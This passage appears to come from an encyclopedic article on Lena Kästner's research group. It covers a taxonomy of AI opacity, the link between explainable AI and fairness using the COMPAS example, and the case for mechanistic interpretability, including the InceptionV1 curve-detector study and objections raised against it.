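| Analytical | Missing skills and knowledge | A patient cannot read code | Educate people, tailor explanations or defer to experts |
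| Analytical | Missing tools | Nobody has yet built the software needed to analyse a system | Develop XAI methods and visualisations |
| Analytical | Lacking resources | The analysis takes too much computing power | Find more, or choose a model that needs less |
| Socio-technical | Epistemic dependence | A programmer cannot assess a colleague's contribution | Pool expertise, and build institutions that deserve trust |
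| Socio-technical | Lost knowledge | The last programmers who know an old language retire | Keep documentation, train successors or replace the system |
| Socio-technical | Intentional concealment | A company protects a trade secret | Pass laws, use open-source software or reverse-engineer the system |

Several sources can affect one system at once, and Mann and colleagues admit that the boundaries between them are loose. Lost knowledge, for instance, is also a kind of missing knowledge. They still sketch how to use the list. An investigator first asks whether someone is hiding the system's workings and, if not, whether experts understand it. If experts do, laypeople probably lack skills or tools. If they don't, the problem is more likely to be complexity, foreign representation or dependence on other experts. Mann and colleagues had not tested this procedure with practitioners.

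The list shows that XAI methods are among the remedies for complexity, foreign representation and missing tools, but that they can do nothing when the problem is that a programmer has retired, and little when it is a trade secret. The list also departs from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's older definition of opacity, which is relative to what a person knows, or could know given their nature. Mann and colleagues object that removing a person's limitations is not always the best way to deal with a system that would be hard for anyone to understand.

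Large language models are an example. The Crooked Timber blog post *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) says that neither users nor engineers can survey the steps behind a model's output in real time, and that they probably could not always do so afterwards. It also says that organisations create new sources of opacity as they build the models into their work. In the terms of the 2023 list, better tools might ease the first problem, but the second is partly socio-technical.

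### Fairness over a system's lifetime

The claim that XAI makes AI fairer is as common as the claim that it builds trust, and members of Kästner's group critically analysed it in much the same way. *Mapping the Potential of Explainable AI for Fairness Along the AI Lifecycle* (Deck, Schomäcker et al., 2024) distinguishes eight desiderata that researchers conflate under the name "fairness" and matches each to the stages of a system's life, from the first formulation of the problem to everyday use.

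Before anyone collects data, developers need to understand fairness, including which kinds of fairness conflict. They then need data that do not misrepresent people or simply reproduce past injustice, and a model that passes formal, statistical tests. Once the system is in use, it matters whether people perceive it as fair, whether human overseers correct its unfair outputs, whether affected people can contest a decision, and whether the effects stay fair over the years. The eighth desideratum, informational fairness, means being open about the other seven.

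Their test case is COMPAS, a program that many American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its developer, Northpointe, had checked it for predictive parity, which requires that "high risk" labels be correct equally often for different groups. Journalists at ProPublica tested it for equalized odds, which requires that different groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, and found that the program disadvantaged Black defendants.

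Both sides can have their figures right. In a made-up example, 50 of 100 people in group A will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in group B. A program labels 50 people in A as high risk, 40 of them correctly, and 20 people in B, 16 of them correctly. The label is right 80% of the time in both groups, so the program has predictive parity. But it also labels 10 of the 50 people in A who would not reoffend (20%), and only 4 of the 80 in B (5%), so people who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be labeled high risk in A as in B.

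Explaining the program's inner workings would not show which measure to prefer. Deck and colleagues think Northpointe could have foreseen the conflict by calculating both measures, which is simple statistics that many researchers would not call XAI. Popular XAI methods such as LIME and SHAP estimate how much each feature of a case contributed to the output. Even if race contributed nothing, the program may be unfair, because other features, such as the number of previous arrests, can stand in for race where police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily. Deck and colleagues warn against treating such results as proof of fairness, and cite evidence that feature-based explanations can make human decisions less fair.

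They respond by widening the term "XAI" to cover any information that improves someone's understanding of an AI system, including where the training data came from, what values guided the design and whom to contact with a complaint. A rejected applicant may well get more from knowing where to complain than from a chart of feature weights. The drawback is that this definition makes it very hard to deny that XAI can help with fairness. Deck and colleagues come close to granting this for informational fairness, where they say that XAI is the desideratum itself.

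Deck and colleagues' discussion of perceived fairness also raises a difficulty for the 2021 model. They warn that developers who aim only to make people feel fairly treated may produce "placebic" explanations, which reassure without informing. If empty explanations can win acceptance, then an explanation can satisfy a desideratum without producing understanding. Langer and colleagues could reply that such people still cannot tell whether the system is fair, which is a good reason to keep the epistemic side separate. COMPAS raises a more practical problem, which Deck and colleagues acknowledge. All their suggestions assume that the developer wants to be fair, and a company that sells a secret product for profit may not.

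The team kept publishing after the grant ended. The University of Bayreuth's *Projekte* lists among its EIS publications a 2026 article in *AI and Ethics* by Schomäcker, Speith, Deck, Thorsten Helfer, Hanwei Zhang and Kästner, "What is AI ethics, and what is it good for?" The group had already worked to clarify the terms "fairness" and "opacity", and the article's subtitle, "Clarifying debates on AI ethics", suggests that it does the same for the whole field.

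### Hype, regulation and chatbots

By July 2025 Kästner was publicly criticising the sort of reasoning with which EIS had begun. In the abstract of her lecture on responsible AI, she traced the hype about XAI to the idea that making opaque systems explainable will "in one way or the other" help to ensure that they are safe, trustworthy and fair. The weakness of this idea is that it leaves open how explainability would help, which her group had spent several years finding out matters. She also planned to use the lecture, which did not propose giving up on XAI, to sketch research that would address its limitations.

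For her fellowship at the Weizenbaum Institute, Kästner was to study how to regulate AI so that it meets society's requirements, how to attribute accountability when organisations deploy it, and how far such practices fit the notions of causality that philosophers and lawyers use. The last topic leads back to her dissertation. Courts often ask whether a harm would have happened but for someone's action, which is close to Woodward's idea that causes make a difference. If a recruiter rejects a good candidate on the advice of faulty software, it may be true that she would have got the job if any one of the recruiter, the developer or the manager who bought the program had acted differently. The test then picks out all three and does not settle whom to hold accountable.

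Her current project on deepfakes is called "For the Greater Good? Deepfakes in Criminal Prosecution" (FoGG). Deepfakes are realistic images, recordings or videos made or altered with AI. The title suggests that the project is about whether the authorities might be justified in using deepfakes, which people mostly discuss as a tool for criminals.

The University of Bayreuth announced a public talk by Kästner for June 2026 on whether Claude and ChatGPT think. The talk was to explain how large language models work and what their limits are, and to cover the "Dead Internet", the idea that bots now produce much of what appears online. Agnes Koschmider, a professor of business informatics, was to follow with advice on recognising AI-generated images. The announcement does not include Kästner's own view on whether chatbots think.

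## The case for studying AI systems as biologists study organisms

EIS started from the idea that an explanation has to suit a particular person in a particular situation. While leading the project, Kästner came to think that safety also requires knowing how a trained system works as a whole, which even a large number of such explanations would not provide. She and Barnaby Crook, one of her doctoral students, make this case in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024). They argue that once AI systems become complex enough, researchers should investigate them as biologists investigate organisms.

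Programmers choose a network's number of layers and its training procedure, but they do not usually anticipate what its parts will do, so knowing the design is not enough to understand how the trained network works. Kästner and Crook therefore call for mechanistic interpretability (MI), research into how a trained AI system's internal parts work together to produce its behaviour. A small community, largely in industry, was already doing this research.

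Kästner had sketched the approach by July 2021, when she gave a job talk at Bayreuth. In her abstract, in the University of Bayreuth's *Philosophy, Computer Science & Artificial Intelligence Job Talks* (2021), she proposed to draw on debates about mechanisms and on the pattern account she had developed with Haueis to work out which norms guide XAI research. She also promised a comparison with other disciplines but did not yet mention organisms.

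### The limits of divide-and-conquer

Kästner and Crook call the usual approach in XAI a divide-and-conquer strategy. Researchers develop a range of methods, identify the situations in which people need explanations, and match the methods to the situations. One such method, LIME, works with any classifier. It makes many small changes to the input, records the resulting outputs, and fits a simple linear model whose weights indicate which features mattered most. Other methods produce counterfactual explanations, like the one about the job applicant's employment gap.

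Both kinds of method are useful, and Kästner and Crook want to keep them. But neither shows how a network's internal structure turns inputs into outputs, or how the network will behave in untested situations. Adding more methods does not necessarily help, because their results can remain unconnected. An EEG, for example, measures the brain's electrical activity but cannot show how the brain is built.

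Kästner and Crook want what they call "holistic" explanations, which capture the entire functional structure of a trained model. This is more demanding than a "global" explanation of the model's overall behaviour. A partial dependence plot is global because it shows how a model's average output changes with one feature, such as how predicted default risk rises with loan size. It doesn't describe the parts of the model that produce this relationship. Kästner and Crook grant that an ideal global method could deliver a holistic explanation, but they think no existing method comes close.

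Kästner and Crook argue that safety needs holistic explanations because nobody can test a system on every possible input, so one that passed its tests may still fail on something new. Their example is CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to predict which text accompanied an image on the internet. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A method like LIME could highlight the label, but it would not explain why CLIP relied on the label and ignored the fruit. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to understand and predict. Kästner and Crook ask readers to imagine a system with the same weakness scanning for weapons at an airport.

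The example is a good argument for looking inside AI systems but a weaker one for holistic explanation, because the researchers explained the failure with one group of neurons and did not need to know how the rest of CLIP worked. A tester who happened to think of labelling an apple could also have found the fault without looking inside CLIP, but knowing about the neurons gives testers a reason to try it.

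### How researchers took a curve detector apart

Kästner and Crook's main case study comes from Chris Olah and colleagues, who published a series of investigations of the image-classification network InceptionV1 in the online journal Distill up to 2021. InceptionV1 applies small filters across an image, and each layer works on the results of the one before, so early layers can respond to edges and later ones to shapes and objects. The researchers wanted to know how the network detects curves.

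They began with feature visualisation, in which a computer generates the image that makes a chosen neuron respond most strongly. If the image is full of curves at one angle, the neuron may be a curve detector. The image is only a first clue to what the neuron does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point to studies in which such visualisations looked compelling but had little to do with the computation they were supposed to explain.

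The researchers next labelled the neurons in the first five layers and grouped them into families, such as those that respond to lines, curves or colour contrasts. This gave them a list of parts with a suspected function for each, but no account of how the parts interact. To learn how they interact, the researchers traced the connections from the curve detectors back to the input. Simple edge filters feed into rough line detectors, which feed into detectors for lines and early curves, and these combine into full curve detectors. Much of this wiring repeats at different angles, so one description covers many neurons. The circuit spans five layers and has about 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences can describe its algorithm.

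The researchers confirmed that the neurons respond to curves in photographs. But the neurons might have learned to recognise only a limited set of curved objects, so the researchers also tested them with synthetic images. The neurons kept responding to curves whatever their colour and whether or not they were filled in, whereas detectors for particular objects should have been more selective.

Finally, one of the researchers built the circuit by hand, choosing the weights of a network with the same structure instead of training it. The copy responded to the same images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook consider this a "severe test", the philosopher Deborah Mayo's term for a test that a hypothesis would very probably fail if it were false. The result shows that the algorithm the researchers described is enough to detect curves in roughly the way InceptionV1 does. Similar responses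 alone would not prove that the two networks work alike inside. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish an explanation that predicts a model's outputs from one that also matches its intermediate steps. The hand-built circuit is convincing because the researchers had already traced those steps in the original.

For Kästner and Crook, the case shows what a pattern recognition practice can achieve in AI. The researchers found the circuit by combining several tools and using each result to decide what to check next. However, they explained only one ability in the early layers of InceptionV1. That is far from a holistic explanation even of this network, which is now very old and very small.

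### Six objections

Kästner and Crook answer six objections to their proposal, and research from 2025 and 2026 makes it possible to check some of the answers.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, too many for anyone to inspect one by one. Kästner and Crook reply that researchers look for patterns, which can involve many parameters and recur throughout a network, and that computers can do some of the looking. Later work supports the second point. *Mechanist* (2026) presents an AI system that takes a scientific goal from its user, finds relevant features in a model, and designs and runs experiments on them. It can work alone, although its developers recommend pairing it with a human scientist. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2024 researchers could extract features from models with billions of parameters. But identifying features does not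 explain how they work together, and Barez and colleagues still count incompleteness and scalability among the field's open problems.

**Missing concepts.** A network may use features for which people have no words. Kästner and Crook answer that scientists invent concepts all the time, and that Olah's team borrowed the idea of a recurring "motif" from systems biology. They see little reason to think networks contain anything people fundamentally cannot grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat this as a conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and argue that MI cannot succeed unless it is true. The curve detector is weak evidence for the principle, because people already had a concept of curves.

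Neuroscientists do not fully understand the brain after decades of work, which may make biology seem a discouraging model for AI research. Kästner and Crook are more hopeful about AI because researchers know every connection weight, can perform any experiment with complete precision, and can design networks that are easier to study. These advantages help, but the experiments can still be hard to interpret. When scientists briefly silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song suffers at once, but after permanent damage to the same region, the song recovers. Hu and colleagues compare this with language models, in which later components can partly make up for one that researchers have switched off. In both cases, the experimenter sees the effect of losing a part mixed with the rest of the system's reaction.

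**Resistance to decomposition.** Networks spread their processing over many neurons, and one neuron often contributes to several unrelated tasks. Kästner and Crook reply that the parts need not be neurons, and that how far a network can be decomposed is a matter of degree that only research can settle. Anthropic's work on a small language model, described in Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2026), supports their reply. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses each pattern of activity across many neurons as a combination of a few features. It broke a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences and legal language. A blinded human evaluator found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons.

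Researchers can decompose the same network in more than one way. They get coarser or finer features depending on how many they ask for, and Hu and colleagues report that individual features may change when researchers retrain the autoencoder. Choosing between candidate circuits is also difficult. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, made controlled edits to known circuits in language models and compared candidates of equal size. A standard kind of test, which intervenes on the network to see whether a circuit accounts for its behaviour, sometimes gave the better score to the circuit that reproduced the behaviour less well. Decomposing networks may still be possible, but a good score does not prove that an explanation is correct.

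One objection is that companies may release models faster than anyone can explain them. Kästner and Crook answer that the effort may be worthwhile where the stakes are high, and that findings about one model may transfer to others. Studies cited by Hu and colleagues offer some support for transfer, because a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly stable across training and model size even as the components that carried it out changed. Kästner and Crook add that slowness could be an advantage, because democratic politics would have time to catch up if regulators required some mechanistic explanation before a company could deploy a consequential system. Such a rule would need a standard for what counts as enough explanation. Kästner and Crook say they cannot give one in general, and the results of Geng and colleagues suggest that a single test score would be a poor standard.

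Others doubt that the effort put into MI has been worthwhile. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, noted that Google DeepMind had made MI a lower priority in March 2025, and wrote that years of effort had failed to provide insight into AI behaviour. That is too strong as a universal claim, because the curve circuit is a modest insight into AI behaviour. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies to sceptics with cases in which interpretability led to better models, including a record-setting image classifier in 2013. These cases show gains in performance rather than the gains in safety that Kästner and Crook promised. Barez and colleagues, who set out to establish whether understanding models makes them safer, still consider it unclear whether current methods can deal with the most serious failures.

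**Social settings.** Even a fully explained model may behave unpredictably among people. Kästner and Crook concede that MI cannot predict everything that will happen after deployment, but they expect it to do better than divide-and-conquer. Their answer does not address a difficulty that Ayonrinde and Jaburi identify, which is that MI explains models, whereas people deal with systems, in which a model may use tools, call other models or work alongside other agents. A holistic explanation of a model could therefore still be a partial explanation of the product that contains it, just as studying one bird closely may not explain how a flock moves. This gap matters more now that companies deploy models as teams of agents.

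### How others have used the paper

Many citations of the paper are brief. Blopig's blog post *Peering Inside the Black Box* takes a definition of MI from it, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention it among earlier philosophical work. Their own definition conflicts with Kästner's views. They require an MI explanation to be about a model, causal, falsifiable and "ontic", meaning that it refers to things that really exist in the model and does not merely help people make predictions. Kästner and Haueis had argued that ontic norms are useless in research without epistemic ones. The disagreement is limited, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that the best explanation depends on what its users already know and want to do.

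Rabiza engages with the paper much more closely. He adopts the comparison with organisms, goes through the curve detector again and adds the Anthropic case. He also asks whether a neural network is a mechanism at all, a question Kästner and Crook leave aside. Some philosophers require a mechanistic explanation to include all the relevant physical details, but a network is usually a mathematical structure that ordinary chips simulate. Rabiza answers that the organisation of a network's functions is enough for XAI, and that the result can be treated as a "mechanism sketch" with the hardware left out. He is also more cautious about who benefits. An explanation that helps an engineer may mean nothing to a layperson, so in his view MI does not replace the methods that Kästner and Crook associate with divide-and-conquer.

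In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) build on the 2024 paper's claims that MI is a coordinated scientific effort and that it looks for mechanisms in the philosophers' sense. But they reject the assumption that every network has one true decomposition. Biologists study cells, organs and ecosystems without deciding which is the real level, and Williams and colleagues think MI researchers should likewise choose the decomposition that suits their purpose. If they are right, the unstable features are less worrying, but a model may have no single holistic explanation. Kästner could easily accept this, since she argued earlier that scientists combine perspectives that do not fit into a single hierarchy of levels. It is harder to reconcile with the 2024 paper's diagram, which shows a system as such a hierarchy.

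The sharpest criticism has been of the field rather than this paper, and its researchers no longer agree on Kästner and Crook's goal. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes a recent split between an ambitious camp, which hopes for a full explanatory theory, and a pragmatic camp, which mostly wants targeted interventions for particular cases. Kästner and Crook's call for holistic explanation fits the ambitious camp, but CLIP, their best example of a safety benefit, would suit the pragmatic camp just as well.

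### Explaining the model and explaining the world

Kästner and Crook also expect MI to help science. Neural networks predict protein structures and brain activity very well, but critics complain that they don't help anyone understand proteins or brains. If that is because nobody can interpret what the networks have learned, MI should help, and scientists might then rebuild the networks in a transparent form. *Don't Fear the Bogeyman* (Kästner and Crook, 2023), a companion paper on neuroscience, had already denied any fundamental trade-off between a network's predictive success and the understanding it can provide.

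But a network can predict well without having learned how the world works. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, object that interpretability is about "interpreting the *model*, not the *world*", and the evidence they review is mixed. In models trained on proteins, sparse autoencoders have recovered features that match known biological concepts, such as binding sites. In models trained on single cells, researchers found circuits that reflect which genes tend to be active together rather than which genes control others. Another team's models, trained on planetary orbits, predicted the planets' paths accurately but had not learned Newtonian mechanics, so even interpreting them perfectly would not have revealed the law of gravity.

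This limits Kästner and Crook's claim without refuting it. A transparent version of the orbit model would be no better as physics, but researchers did learn by looking inside the model that they shouldn't treat it as a theory of planetary motion. Hu and colleagues sensibly describe a mechanism that researchers find in a model as a hypothesis about the world, which they then have to test with independent evidence.

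In his doctoral thesis, *Understanding and the Black Box Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Crook treats understanding as a set of abilities and says that MI can provide detailed explanations but requires significant time and labour. He argues that neural networks, together with XAI, can improve our understanding of the brain. He is much less hopeful about psychiatry, where Kästner had recommended borrowing XAI methods. He argues that even if researchers overcame the opacity of AI systems, data-driven methods would be unlikely to transform patient outcomes.
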